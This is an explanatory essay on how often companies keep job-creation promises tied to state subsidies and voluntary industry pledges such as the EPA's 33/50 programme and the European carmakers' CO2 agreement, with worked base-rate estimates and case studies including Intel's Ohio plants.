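Michigan's development agency called the report "false and misleading". It told Michigan Public that Ford has until spring 2028 to create 1,700 jobs at its battery plant in Marshall, and that the battery maker Our Next Energy has until 2029. The agency is right that it is too early to count these promises as missed. But Ford originally promised 2,500 jobs at Marshall, so creating 1,700 would keep only the amended promise. Our Next Energy had created 48 of its 2,112 promised jobs and then announced layoffs at the start of 2026. Some of the other projects are over. The battery company Gotion, for instance, never built its plant.

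In *Michigan Senate race*, McCullough (2026) found that companies supported by Michigan's main fund for large projects had reported creating 1,846 of the 14,559 jobs they had promised, or 13%, by October 2025. One solar manufacturer accounted for two-thirds of the reported jobs. The state had verified none of them, because the first check isn't due until December 2027.

The economists Slattery and Zidar (2020) studied what places gain by winning megadeals, which none of these counts measures. They compared places that won large deals with the runners-up for the same deals. The winners gained on the order of 1,000 jobs in the company's industry relative to the runners-up. An average gain of that size suggests that many large projects get built. But they found little evidence of extra jobs in other industries and no effect on the county's overall growth. Dong and colleagues summarize the study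 as finding minimal evidence that megadeals lead to job creation.

Even the gain in the company's own industry does not establish that the subsidy caused it. The gain measures the effect of a company coming to one place instead of another, and the company might have chosen the winning place without a subsidy.

### Counting deals and counting jobs

Suppose a state signs ten deals for 70 jobs each and one deal for 3,000. Seven of the small deals produce exactly 70 jobs each, while the other three and the large one produce none.

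| Deals | Jobs promised | Jobs delivered | Deals kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven small deals | 490 | 490 | 7 |
| Three small deals | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| One large deal | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3,700 | 490 | 7 of 11 |

Companies kept 64% of their deals but delivered 13% of the promised jobs, so the state and a critic can cite very different figures that are both true. The 64% counts every deal equally, while the 13% depends almost entirely on the large deal. If that deal had produced 1,500 jobs, companies would have delivered 54% of the promised jobs and still kept 64% of their deals.

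This explains only part of the gap between the 63% for listed companies and the 9% for Michigan's front pages, because Michigan's rate is low even when counted by story. The records also differ in which deals they include and when the counting stops.

| Record | Published or calculated rate | What makes it higher or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Listed companies in 20 states, 2004–2015 | 63% of deals | Higher because it covers only programmes that publish results, and few very large deals |
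| Ohio, awards that ended in 2023 and 2024 | 41% of awards | Lower because a narrow miss on jobs or pay counts as a failure |
| North Carolina Department of Commerce's 2024 grant report | 12% of grants had run to the end; 44% terminated | Lower because 41% were still active |
| Michigan front pages, 2000–2020 | 15% of stories; 9% of jobs | Lower because some promises count twice and missing reports often count as zero |
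| Michigan megadeals since 2019 | 3% of jobs | Lower because some deadlines are still ahead and the count omits disputed jobs |

Amendments raise reported compliance rates. Ohio's auditors measure companies against the agreement "as modified", so a company that negotiated an easier target can pass. Kasler reports in *Nearly two-thirds of companies that got incentives from Ohio didn't deliver* that Ohio's auditor, Keith Faber, acknowledged that officials may have renegotiated some deals. Nonprofit Quarterly reported that University of Texas researchers obtained the contracts of 63 Texas Enterprise Fund recipients, 29 of which had amended theirs. If amendments are that common elsewhere, the share of companies that meet their original targets could be well below the share that meet their final ones.

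### Choosing a starting rate for a new deal

A forecast of whether a company will meet its target should use the share of deals that met theirs, while a forecast of how many people it will hire should use the share of promised jobs that were created. It also matters whether the target is the announced number or the contract's minimum. General Motors announced 4,000 jobs for one of the Michigan megadeals, but its contract required only 3,200.

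A listed company in an ordinary deal has about a 60% chance of meeting its original or amended job target, as a reasonable starting estimate. Ohio's 41% is a better estimate when the company is private or must fully meet both a job target and a payroll target.

A state's own record is better still if it covers enough deals. A small record can mislead, since a state where companies kept all of 12 promises has not shown that the next one is certain. One simple correction is to add ten imaginary deals, six of them kept, to match the national rate:

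starting rate = (deals kept + 6) ÷ (all deals + 10)

The state with 12 successes out of 12 then gets 18 ÷ 22, or 82%. Ohio, with 52 out of 127 (41%), gets 58 ÷ 137, or 42%, so the correction barely changes a long record. Ten is a judgement, and a forecaster who thinks states differ a lot should add fewer.

The estimate can then be adjusted for the company's own characteristics. Suppose a listed company promises 80 jobs in Ohio, and federal officials penalised it last year for underpaying workers there. Subtracting the 10 points associated with labour violations from the starting rate of 42% gives about 32%. If the company had also donated to state politicians in a year when the governor was seeking re-election, subtracting a further 13 to 15 points would bring the estimate below 20%. Adding the two deductions is defensible because the researchers found effects of similar size when they considered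 all the predictors together. But the starting rate already includes some companies with bad records, so subtracting the full amount makes the estimate slightly too low. These estimates are best rounded to the nearest five or ten points.

There is no good base rate for how often megadeals keep their promises. None of the eight in Michigan is on course to deliver what officials first announced, and Foxconn did not deliver either, but these few cases attracted attention partly because they went badly. A 10 to 20% chance of reaching the original headline number is a starting estimate consistent with the widely reported cases. The estimate should be higher for reaching the contract's minimum, particularly if construction has begun.

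A job forecast is more useful if it gives the chances of several outcomes rather than a single percentage. For a hypothetical 3,000-job plant, a forecaster might put the chance of no jobs at 50%, close to the share of Michigan's front-page stories that came to nothing. The chance of 1,000 jobs might be 30%, and the chance of the full 3,000 might be 20%. The average is 900 jobs, or 30% of the promise, although 900 is not one of the three outcomes. A village deciding whether to borrow money for the plant's roads and water pipes should check that it could repay the loan if nobody is hired.

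## How often voluntary industry pledges are kept

A subsidy deal at least ends in a count of workers. A voluntary pledge may cover a whole industry, and the promised result, such as less pollution or less child labour, can change for reasons that have nothing to do with the companies. People who claim that a pledge worked may mean any of three things:

- The companies hit the target.
- The pledge caused a change, so the result has additionality.
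- The problem shrank.

To find out whether a pledge caused a change, researchers need a comparison, usually with similar companies that did not sign. If a law bans a chemical, its makers will meet any target for phasing it out, whether or not they signed a pledge. Growing traffic can also push total emissions up even as carmakers build cleaner cars.

### Toxic chemicals and the 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury. The programme, called 33/50, aimed to cut national releases by 33% from 1988 levels by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Each company chose its own target. Companies that joined got publicity and a certificate, and they could drop out without penalty (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011, *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*). The EPA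 stated that they would get no relief from normal enforcement (quoted in Innes and Sam, 2008).

The law already required companies to report their releases to a public register, so anyone could compare companies that joined the pledge with companies that did not. EPA (1999) gives the results.

| | Companies | 1988–1990, before the programme | 1990–1995 | 1988–1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined | 1,294 | −20.5% | −54.6% | −63.9% |
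| Did not join | 8,873 | −7.1% | −35.8% | −40.4% |
| All | 10,167 | −15.4% | −46.9% | −55.1% |

The country reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early. Of the 779 companies whose pledges the agency could measure against the 1988 baseline, 593 (76%) kept them. That is higher than the 63% of job targets that listed companies met, but the companies making these pledges had set their own targets. The 186 that fell short delivered about a quarter of the reductions they had pledged.

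It is much less clear that the programme caused the reductions. Before it existed, the companies that later joined were cutting releases almost three times as fast as the others. *Toxic Substances*, a report published partway through the programme by the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, attributed 26% of the reductions to companies that had not joined. It dated 40% of all the reductions to before the programme began.

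A straight-line forecast would also have come close to the actual 1995 figure of 672 million pounds. Releases fell by 115 million pounds a year from 1988 to 1990, and at that pace they would have reached 688 million in 1995. Two years are a weak basis for a trend, and a constant percentage decline would have left releases at about 830 million pounds, too high to meet the target. Still, the country could have met its target without a large effect from the programme.

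The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, also helped. Under it, the United States banned production of two of the 17 chemicals from 1996 because they damage the ozone layer, and one of them accounted for a fifth of the total reduction by that year. The other 15 chemicals fell by 50% by 1995, so the country would have barely met the goal without the ban.

Economists disagree about whether the 33/50 programme reduced releases. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied the chemical industry and found that joining led to a significant decline in releases between 1991 and 1993. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, studied 19 industry groups up to 1995 and concluded that the decline was a trend independent of the programme.

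Studies of individual facilities have produced conflicting results on whether the EPA's voluntary 33/50 programme reduced toxic releases. In their 2011 paper, Vidovic and Khanna compared 2,034 facilities whose parent companies had all joined the programme. The facilities that made their own commitments did no better than the rest. *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) reports that releases fell significantly faster at participating facilities. The 2011 comparison would miss any effect that a parent company's pledge had on all its facilities, so it can't show that the programme as a whole achieved nothing.

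### Electric utilities and Climate Challenge

In 1993 President Clinton promised to return US greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000, and his administration considered a cap on emissions with tradable credits. Electric utilities had a lot to lose from a cap. Their trade associations negotiated a voluntary programme, Climate Challenge, with the Department of Energy, which said on its website that an effective voluntary effort might remove the need for legislation. By 2000 utilities had signed 124 agreements covering about 60% of the sector's carbon emissions (Delmas and Montes-Sancho 2009, *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*). Each utility set its own commitment for 2000, reported on its own progress and could leave at any time.

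The programme made no measurable difference overall. *Voluntary behavior by electric utilities* (Welch, Mazur and Bretschneider, 2000) covered its first two years and the 50 largest utilities east of the Rocky Mountains. According to Delmas and Montes-Sancho, it found that participants did not cut their emissions significantly more than other utilities. Their own study, which ran to 2000 and covered 132 utilities, also found no significant difference in carbon dioxide per unit of electricity.

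The 62 early joiners, which signed at the opening ceremony in March 1995, cut their emissions rate significantly more than the 49 utilities that never joined, but the 21 that signed later did not. Delmas and Montes-Sancho put the relative cut at 14.1% for early joiners and 1.6% for all participants together. But their worked example for an early joiner implies a fall of about 70%, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

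Early joiners tended to be large, visible members of the main trade association. They had more dealings with regulators, and their states' members of Congress voted more often for environmental laws. They had already invested more in pollution controls. Late joiners had invested less than even the utilities that stayed out. For them, signing may have been an easy way to avoid criticism. Nine months after the ceremony, a campaign group put one utility, Virginia Power, on a list of the worst polluters partly because it had not joined.

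The researchers tried to separate the effect of joining from these differences by estimating how likely each utility was to join early, late or never. This helps only to the extent that their data capture the reasons for joining. For instance, a utility that already planned to burn less coal would have had good reason to sign early.

The power sector's carbon dioxide emissions rose by 20% between 1990 and 1999, according to the environmental group NRDC. Yet in 1996 the Department of Energy had announced that participants would "reduce, avoid, or sequester" more than 44 million tonnes of carbon by 2000, almost half the cuts the country had pledged. Both could be true partly because a utility can claim to have "avoided" emissions by comparing itself with a dirtier plan that it never carried out, even as its actual emissions rise.

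### The European carmakers' agreement

In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers Association (ACEA) promised that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, down 25% from 186 grams in 1995. The pledge also included an interim range of 165 to 170 grams for 2003 and a possible extension to 120 grams by 2012, according to DieselNet's *EU*. The target applied to all the members' cars together, so no company had its own target. Japanese and Korean carmakers promised to reach 140 grams by 2009.

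Everyone used the same official laboratory test, and the European Commission published the averages each year. Its *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010) gives the final figures in grams per kilometre.

| Carmakers | 2000 | 2003 | 2006 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European | 169.2 | 162.5 | 159.7 | 152.3 | 145.1 |
| Japanese | 179.6 | 172.0 | 161.4 | 153.7 | 142.6 |
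| Korean | 184.2 | 178.7 | 164.3 | 151.5 | 141.8 |

All three groups of carmakers missed their targets. The Europeans made about three-quarters of the cut they had promised. The Japanese and Koreans came within three grams of their targets, helped by a financial crisis that pushed buyers towards smaller cars.

Nearly every large carmaker selling in Europe had signed, so there was no obvious comparison group. The best available evidence is the change of pace when the Commission abandoned the agreement. In February 2007 it announced that it would propose a law because the voluntary agreement "did not succeed" (European Commission's *Results of the review of the Community Strategy to reduce CO2 emissions* (2007)). The European carmakers' average CO2 emissions fell by 1.6 grams per kilometre a year from 2000 to 2006, and by 4.9 grams per kilometre a year over the next three years.

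The coming law probably accounts for only part of the improvement. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), by Transport & Environment, a group that campaigns for cleaner transport, also cites record oil prices and new carbon-based car taxes. The recession and government payments for scrapping old cars also lowered the 2009 figure.

Engines became cleaner, but the EU's carbon dioxide emissions from road transport still rose by 26% between 1990 and 2004, while its total greenhouse gas emissions fell by almost 5%. Between 1995 and 2004, cars became bigger and more powerful, which offset part of the gain in efficiency, and people drove more.

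### Food, drink and cocoa

The Healthy Weight Commitment shows how easily companies can beat a target that they were already on course to exceed. In 2010, 16 large US food and drink companies pledged to sell 1 trillion fewer calories a year by 2012, and 1.5 trillion fewer by 2015, than they had sold in 2007. Researchers at the University of North Carolina, funded by a health foundation, used sales data to check the result. They found that the companies' annual sales fell from 60.4 trillion calories in 2007 to 54 trillion in 2012, more than four times the cut promised for 2015.

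The companies hit their target, but the pledge may have changed very little. The baseline was three years old when they signed, so some of the fall had already happened. The researchers found that, among households with children, purchases from these companies fell less after the pledge than expected from earlier trends. The national adult obesity rate kept rising, from about 36% in 2009–2010 to 42% in 2017–2018.

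In 2011 the British government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal, in which companies and other organisations chose from pledges on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work, and reported on their own progress. Knai and colleagues (2015), in *Has a public–private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England?*, compared the signatories' plans for food with what they were already doing. Most of the measures had started before the companies signed or would probably have happened anyway. Knai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about alcohol.

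Drinks companies also promised to take a billion units of alcohol a year out of the market by the end of 2015, and the government reported that they had met the target early. Public health researchers objected that the government's estimate could not separate changes to products from changes in what people chose to drink.

The Harkin–Engel Protocol, on child labour in cocoa farming, followed the clearest threat of legislation and had one of the worst results. In June 2001 the US House of Representatives voted to fund a "slave free" label for chocolate. The industry lobbied against the measure and in September signed the protocol, which Senator Tom Harkin and Representative Eliot Engel had brokered. The companies promised industry-wide standards by July 2005 for certifying that cocoa had been grown without the worst forms of child labour.

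They missed that date. The parties moved the deadline to 2008, for a certification system covering half the cocoa-growing areas of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, and then to 2010. That year they replaced certification with a new goal, a 70% cut in the worst forms of child labour in the two countries' cocoa sectors by 2020. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, found that child labour in cocoa rose instead, from 31% of children in farming households in the cocoa-growing areas in 2008–2009 to 45% in 2018–2019. The industry clearly missed its target, though cocoa production had grown by more than half, so the rate might have risen even further without the companies' programmes.

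### Target, cause and problem

| Pledge | Did the companies hit the target? | Did the pledge cause a change? | Did the problem shrink? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 | Yes, a year early | Disputed | Yes |
| Climate Challenge | Emissions did not return to the 1990 level | Possibly among early joiners | No |
| European carmakers | No | Unclear | No |
| Healthy Weight Commitment | Yes, by a wide margin | Little sign of it | Obesity kept rising |
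| Responsibility Deal | The government reported success on alcohol | Mostly not | Unclear |
| Cocoa protocol | No, after several extensions | Unclear | No |

Six well-known cases don't give a reliable base rate for industry pledges. For a single company with a measurable target of its own, the 76% from the 33/50 programme is a reasonable upper estimate, because that programme had compulsory reporting and falling releases. For an industry-wide target, it is better to extend the existing trend to the deadline and see whether it reaches the target. That method would have predicted success for the Healthy Weight Commitment and, if the trend is extended in a straight line, for 33/50.

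The forecast needs regular updating because trends change. From 1995 to 2000, average CO2 emissions from new European cars fell by more than 3 grams per kilometre a year, fast enough to come within a few grams of the 140-gram target by 2008. From 2003 to 2006, they fell by less than 1 gram a year, and extending that trend would have shown that the industry was going to miss the target.

Larger comparisons suggest that voluntary programmes typically have a small effect. Resources (2007), the magazine of the research group Resources for the Future, summarised case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan. The estimated effects ranged from nothing to 28%, with the highest estimate for 33/50. The energy and climate programmes all reduced emissions by less than 10%, typically by about 5%. Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008) reports that Darnall and Sides pooled nine earlier studies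 and also found disappointing results. They partly blamed weak goals, and Darnall argued that specific, challenging goals improve performance.

### What successful pledges have in common

A threat of regulation should make a company more likely to keep its pledge, but only if the company believes that its own conduct affects what the government does. In the inequality, the threat adds a term to L:

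expected loss from regulation = r × R

Suppose a pledge costs a company $1 million to keep, and the regulation it is meant to prevent would cost the company $50 million. In an industry of five companies, one breach might raise the chance of regulation by 20 percentage points, for an expected loss of $10 million, so the company keeps its pledge. In an industry of a thousand, one breach might raise the chance by 0.1 percentage points, for an expected loss of $50,000, so the company is better off leaving the work to others.

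This is one reason pledges with few members should do better, though the carmakers show that a small group isn't enough. The Commission repeatedly said it was ready to legislate, but for years it did not. In a debate in the European Parliament (2007), Chris Davies, who led its work on the issue, asked why there was still no law some five years after the failure had become evident. If carmakers had concluded that the threat was empty, r was close to zero for all of them. The chocolate companies faced an actual bill in 2001, but it no longer put pressure on them once they signed, and Congress did not revive it when they missed their deadline.

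Companies react differently when the law is certain. In 2016 Britain announced a tax on sugary soft drinks, and many manufacturers cut the sugar in their drinks before the tax took effect in 2018.

Threats can also produce insincere promises. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined US industrial facilities that had committed to police their own compliance with environmental law. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors, and less likely if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions or had poor compliance records. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace traditional enforcement. The facilities were promising to obey existing laws, so the findings apply less directly to pledges that replace a law. Still, they suggest that steady scrutiny after a company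 signs a pledge does more to get it kept than a threat beforehand.

Cost may explain why 33/50 did better than the climate programmes. Khanna and Damon found that joining 33/50 lowered a company's current return on investment but raised its expected long-run profitability, so for many companies the cost of keeping the pledge (C) may have been negative over time. Utilities had fewer cheap options, because they could not filter out carbon dioxide the way a factory can capture a solvent. Cutting emissions largely meant using less fuel, which fuel prices already gave them a reason to do.

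Outside measurement showed whether companies had kept their pledges, but it did not make them do so. The Commission published the carmakers' averages every year, and they still missed their target. Measurement is probably more useful when combined with a penalty, because nobody can then claim not to know who failed. An industry body could penalise members that fall short by expelling them. Critics have noted the absence of this power in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Neither 33/50 nor Climate Challenge, the two best-studied programmes, penalised members for failing, so they provide no evidence of how much expulsion would help.

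From 1996, Denmark refunded almost all of a carbon tax to energy-intensive companies that signed efficiency agreements, and a company that broke its agreement had to repay the full refund. According to Resources, the agreements cut energy use or emissions by an estimated 2 to 8%. Across the programmes it reviewed, stronger incentives persuaded many more companies to join but made only a small difference to how much each one did, which suggests that a penalty can make companies keep modest promises without leading them to promise more.

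### The case for pledges, tested on the carmakers

Supporters argue that voluntary pledges are faster than legislation, help governments and companies learn what is feasible, and can serve as a model for a later law. The argument is strongest where a government lacks the power or the legislative majority to regulate. The EPA launched 33/50 with a letter to chief executives, and its administrator, William Reilly, called the program a "promising experiment" in getting quick results alongside regulation (EPA).

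The carmakers' agreement started quickly, and by 2004 new cars' average emissions had fallen 12% from their 1995 level, before Europe had any binding limit. But the agreement also gave the industry a decade without a binding limit. Transport & Environment (2007) notes that the EU's more ambitious goal of 120 grams had informally slipped to 2012. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set a binding average of 130 grams. It applied to 65% of each maker's new cars in 2012 and to all of them only from 2015, seven years after the industry's own deadline for reaching 140. Nobody can know whether the EU could have passed such a law in 1998, but if it could have, the agreement delayed progress by years.

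The agreement was more useful as a source of learning. It established a common measure and produced yearly data, and the law kept the use of an average across new cars. But the law had to add a separate target for each manufacturer, adjusted for the weight of its cars, with fines for missing it. The old data were of limited use for this. In 2010 the European Commission could not say how far each manufacturer was from its interim targets, because the monitoring system was not detailed enough.

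A government can limit the delay by passing the law at the start and suspending it for as long as the industry stays on course. The interim target then has to be strict enough to reveal a failure in time. A steady decline from 186 grams in 1995 to 140 in 2008 would have reached about 158 in 2003, but the agreement's interim range for that year was 165 to 170. The European carmakers reached 162.5, which beat the interim target but was behind the pace they needed, so a law tied to that range would have stayed suspended.

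## Asking whether the promise still suits the company

A starting rate describes the average company. The next step is to estimate C, the net cost of keeping the promise, for the particular company today rather than on the day of the announcement. This means judging what the company would do if it had promised nothing, and how far costs, demand or its own strategy would have to change before it preferred to break the promise.

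Suppose a company has promised to finish a factory. Finishing it will cost another $1 billion, and the company expects the plant to earn $1.2 billion in today's money, so C is minus $200 million. Walking away would cost $60 million in penalties and lost goodwill. The company will finish the plant unless its expected earnings drop below $940 million, a fall of 22%. Without that $60 million loss, a fall of more than 17% would be enough to make it walk away. The loss therefore changes the decision only if expected earnings fall by between 17% and 22%, so the forecaster mostly needs to know how often earnings forecasts in that industry turn out to be a fifth too high.

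### What the company would have done anyway

Most subsidies go to projects that did not need them. In *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, Bartik (2018) reviewed the research and concluded that a typical incentive changes the decisions of between 2% and 25% of the companies that receive it. The rest would have made a similar decision about where to locate, expand or stay without the incentive. Bartik thinks that many of the underlying studies overstate the share of companies whose decisions changed.

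Like Ruger, BMW gained from officials' doubt. *Exit Options in Firm-Government Negotiations* (Jensen 2017) describes how South Carolina increased its offer to BMW from $35 million to $150 million after Nebraska made a rival bid. BMW's internal documents later showed that Nebraska had never been a contender. Even when a deal is new, outsiders can disagree about whether the company was considering other places. When Tennessee gave Starbucks $30 million in 2026 for an office in Nashville, the state's head of economic development said that the company had narrowed its search to three states, while a state senator told the news service The Center Square that the deal had no competitive component.

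Jensen found a way to measure the bluffing in Texas. Under a programme called Chapter 313, school districts could cut the property tax of companies that made large investments. The law fixed the size of the tax break, so a company that built a $1 billion plant in San Antonio might pay school tax on only $100 million of it. The state ultimately bore the cost, so districts had little reason to refuse applications. But a district could ask the company for a "supplemental payment" before approving the application, and these payments often exceeded 40% of the tax saved, according to UT News' *Texas Lawmakers Need to Rethink Chapter 313* (2017). A company that had already chosen Texas was in a weaker position to refuse a large payment than one with a real alternative.

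Jensen estimated that 15% of the companies would have invested in another state without the programme, based on these payments, the opinions of development professionals and 86 case studies. The payments are indirect evidence, because a company in a hurry might also pay generously. The case studies are stronger evidence, because in many of them the state comptroller had noted signs that the company had already committed to Texas.

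Supporters of the programme argued that a plant built elsewhere would have paid Texas nothing. That is a good argument only for the 15%. Chapter 313 expired at the end of 2022, and lawmakers agreed on a replacement the following year, Texas Standard reported.

A subsidy with low additionality can still be worthwhile if the projects it wins are valuable enough. If an incentive changes the decision on one project in eight, the state pays eight incentives for each project it wins. Bartik (2026) estimated in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of State and Local Incentives* that the benefits to the state's residents exceeded the costs for over two-thirds of 50 large clean-energy projects. Two organisations that work on clean energy funded the research. Bartik recommends aiming the money at distressed places.

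Choosing projects better can lower a subsidy programme's completion rate. Suppose a state subsidises 100 projects. Eighty would have gone ahead without the subsidy, and 70% of those companies keep their promises. The other twenty went ahead only because of the subsidy. They were less promising businesses to begin with, and 35% of them keep their promises. The state can report that companies kept 63 of 100 promises, but only seven of those results happened because of the subsidy. If officials had been able to identify those twenty projects and fund only them, the completion rate would have dropped to 35%, but the state would have got the same seven results with a fifth of the awards.

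These rates are invented, but the pattern appears whenever marginal projects fail more often. It also fits the finding that profitable companies met more of their job targets. Evidence that a company had already decided to go ahead with its project is a reason for an official not to pay.

### The 2004 tax holiday

The problem is worse when a company promises to spend money in a certain way. In 2004 US companies owed tax on foreign profits only when they brought the money home, and many left it abroad. The Homeland Investment Act gave them a one-year tax holiday that exempted 85% of the profits they brought back. A company that had earned $100 abroad and paid $20 of foreign tax would normally have owed another $15 in US tax, but under the holiday it owed $2.25. Members of Congress argued that the law would create more than 500,000 jobs in two years.

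To qualify, a company had to use the money under a domestic investment plan. It could hire and train US workers, build, do research, make certain acquisitions, or pay down debt to protect US jobs. It could not use the money for executive pay, dividends or buying back its own shares. Companies brought home $299 billion in 2005, compared with an average of $62 billion a year from 2000 to 2004.

Dharmapala, Foley and Forbes (2011), in *Watch What I Do, Not What I Say*, used confidential government data to see what happened next. Of the 924 companies in their 2005 sample, 261 had brought profits home. Simply comparing them with the rest could mislead, because a company planning a large investment might bring money home to pay for it. The researchers therefore isolated the increase in money brought home that came from the tax break itself by looking at the companies with most to gain, which paid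 low taxes abroad or owned holding companies or affiliates in tax havens.

Each extra dollar that companies brought home because of the holiday led to less than one cent of extra US investment. The researchers found no increase in US pay or research spending, even among companies that had lobbied for the law. Payouts to shareholders rose by $0.60 to $0.92 for each extra dollar, mostly through share buybacks. The estimates are imprecise, but they clearly suggest that most of the money went to shareholders.

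None of this required a company to break the rules. Suppose a company already plans to spend $100 million of its domestic cash on a factory. It brings home $100 million of foreign profit and assigns that money to the factory, which frees the domestic cash for a share buyback. An auditor who follows the foreign profit will find it in the factory, so the company has formally complied, but the factory would have been built anyway.

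A promise to spend can still matter when a company lacks the money for projects it wants. As Dharmapala and colleagues acknowledge, Faulkender and Petersen (2009) found that companies short of cash invested more at home during the holiday, though they did not hire more. Dharmapala and colleagues object that fewer than half of US multinationals reported the figures behind that result. They also cite a survey in which 6% of the companies that used the holiday said they had previously given up investments because their profits were stuck abroad.

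A drafter who wants extra spending has to write the promise as a total above a baseline, such as the average of the past three years plus any projects the company has already announced. This prevents the easiest trick, which is to count usual or already announced spending as new, but the company can still count growth it had planned privately.

### Intel's plants in Ohio

In January 2022 the chipmaker Intel announced two factories in New Albany, Ohio, with production to start in 2025. *Statewide Impact of Ohio Intel Project Evident in Initial Progress Report* (2024), a release from the governor's office, gives the terms as 3,000 Intel jobs, $405 million in annual payroll and more than $20 billion of investment by 31 December 2028. Ohio paid Intel a $600 million grant in September 2023, years before the plants could open.

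By March 2024 Intel expected the plants to start operating in 2027 or 2028. Intel's *Ohio One Construction Timeline Update* (2025) delayed the start of the first plant to 2030 or 2031 and the second to 2032. The company said it wanted to match production to demand. In July 2025 its new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, slowed construction again, dropped planned projects in Germany and Poland, and told staff and investors that there would be "no more blank checks", according to WYSU's *DeWine says Intel has affirmed its commitment to Ohio* (2025).

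WHIO-TV (2026) reported from Intel's filing with the state that the company had 162 employees on the site at the end of 2025 and had spent $5.26 billion, including $1.53 billion that year. To reach $20 billion by the end of 2028, Intel would have to spend $4.9 billion a year, more than three times what it spent in 2025.

Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, argued that Intel would not abandon a project on which it had already spent billions (WYSU, 2025). Money already spent is not in itself a reason to spend more, but it does reduce the cost of finishing, though not by much here. Intel now puts the cost of the two plants at over $28 billion, so about four-fifths remains to be spent. The $600 million grant is small by comparison. If capital costs 5% a year, a $20 billion plant without customers costs its owner $1 billion a year, so Intel would lose less by repaying the whole grant than by opening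 even one year too early.

Demand has since improved. Intel's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 25% higher than a year before, but the company still ties the pace of construction in Ohio to customer orders, according to WYSU's *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* (2026). A county commissioner said that, as far as he knew, Intel had not ordered the chipmaking machines, which take about two years to arrive. Crews installed the first large roof truss in October, according to *Intel in Ohio*, a page from JobsOhio, the state's private development corporation.

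Intel probably has less than a 5% chance of meeting the original terms by the end of 2028, but it is much more likely that someone will eventually make chips in New Albany. WYSU also mentions reports that the Korean chipmaker SK Hynix might rent part of the site, so Intel may not be the only company making chips there. A tenant's workers might not count towards Intel's 3,000.

### Ultium and Oracle in Tennessee

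Intel's promise came to suit the company less, and that has only partly reversed. Ultium Cells, a battery maker in Tennessee, went through similar changes within a single year. The company, a joint venture of General Motors and the Korean company LG Energy Solution, received $78 million from the state in 2021 for a plant in Spring Hill. The software company Oracle received $65 million that year and promised 8,500 jobs in Nashville. These are the state's two largest cash grants since at least 2018.

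In January 2026 Ultium temporarily laid off 710 workers in Tennessee, and in March it announced that it would restore the jobs by the summer. Oracle announced job cuts that spring, which media reports put at roughly 30,000, but did not make clear how many were in Nashville. Tennessee has not asked either company to return money. The state's head of economic development told The Center Square that Ultium was in compliance because it was bringing its workers back, and that Oracle had longer to deliver because its project was so large.

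By the autumn Ultium was expanding. It planned to invest a further $1 billion by 2028 (Williams, *Ultium to invest additional $1B in Spring Hill plant*) and to add 500 jobs (De Lombaerde, 2026, *Ultium Battery JV to Add 500 Jobs in Tennessee*). *GM plans to produce cheaper long-range EV batteries in Tennessee* (Eggers, 2026) reported in October that Ultium was also converting the factory to a new type of battery. A forecaster who looked at the plant in February would have sharply lowered the odds that the company would keep its promise, and would have had to raise them again eight months later, although Ultium has yet to carry out its plans for 2028.

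There is less evidence on Oracle. Under the state's template contract, a company that creates less than 90% of its promised jobs repays a proportional share of the grant, and one that creates less than 50% repays all of it. If Oracle has those terms, it needs 7,650 jobs to keep the full grant and 4,250 to keep any of it. But the $65 million grant comes to a one-time sum of about $7,600 per job. Like Ruger's grant, it probably won't determine how many people the company employs. Oracle's office leases and job advertisements in Nashville are a better guide to future employment there than the contract.

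### Unable or unwilling

A penalty can persuade a company that is unwilling to keep its promise, but not one that is unable to because it has run out of money. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the company would deliver if the penalty were ten times as large.

Tennessee could usually recover grant money from companies that were reluctant to repay it, but not from insolvent ones. A 2024 state audit found that officials had sought $22.5 million from 14 companies since 2016. Ten of the companies fought the state in court, but it still collected $14.4 million. Seven companies had gone bankrupt or dissolved, and the state wrote off $7.9 million as uncollectible, apparently almost everything that was still unpaid.

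Companies have a motive to say they can't keep a promise when they would rather not, so it helps to look at what else they were spending money on at the time. In 2025 Intel was laying off 15% of its workforce, and money was clearly tight. But Intel says it was also preparing that year to start high-volume production at a new plant in Arizona. It chose to spend its limited funds there rather than in Ohio. In the sense used here that is mostly unwillingness, though it may also have been prudent, because building two Ohio factories with no customers might have left Intel unable to keep any of its promises.

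A forecaster can multiply the chance that a company will be able to keep its promise by the chance that it will want to if it can. If these are 90% and 70%, the chance that it keeps the promise is 63%. Tougher penalties raise only the chance that it will want to. A government can protect itself against insolvency by paying only as the company performs, or by requiring a guarantee from a richer parent company.

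### Four questions for the public record

An outsider can't see a company's internal forecasts, but public documents answer some of the questions that matter most.

| Question | Where to look | What a "yes" suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Has the company already budgeted for the activity? | Annual reports, building permits, orders for slow-to-deliver equipment | It will probably deliver, with little additionality |
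| Does a rival gain if this company complies? | Market shares, and whether rivals made the same promise | The cost of compliance will grow if rivals hold back |
| Does the promise outlast the executive who made it? | Signed contracts, a new chief executive's first statements to investors | A change of leadership is less of a threat |
| Has the company already received the support? | Grant agreements and payment records | Only a clawback or the hope of future support still rewards it for performing |

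Competition affects promises of restraint more than promises about factories. A carmaker that gives up powerful engines may lose buyers to one that still offers them, and AI companies face similar pressure over their safety pledges.

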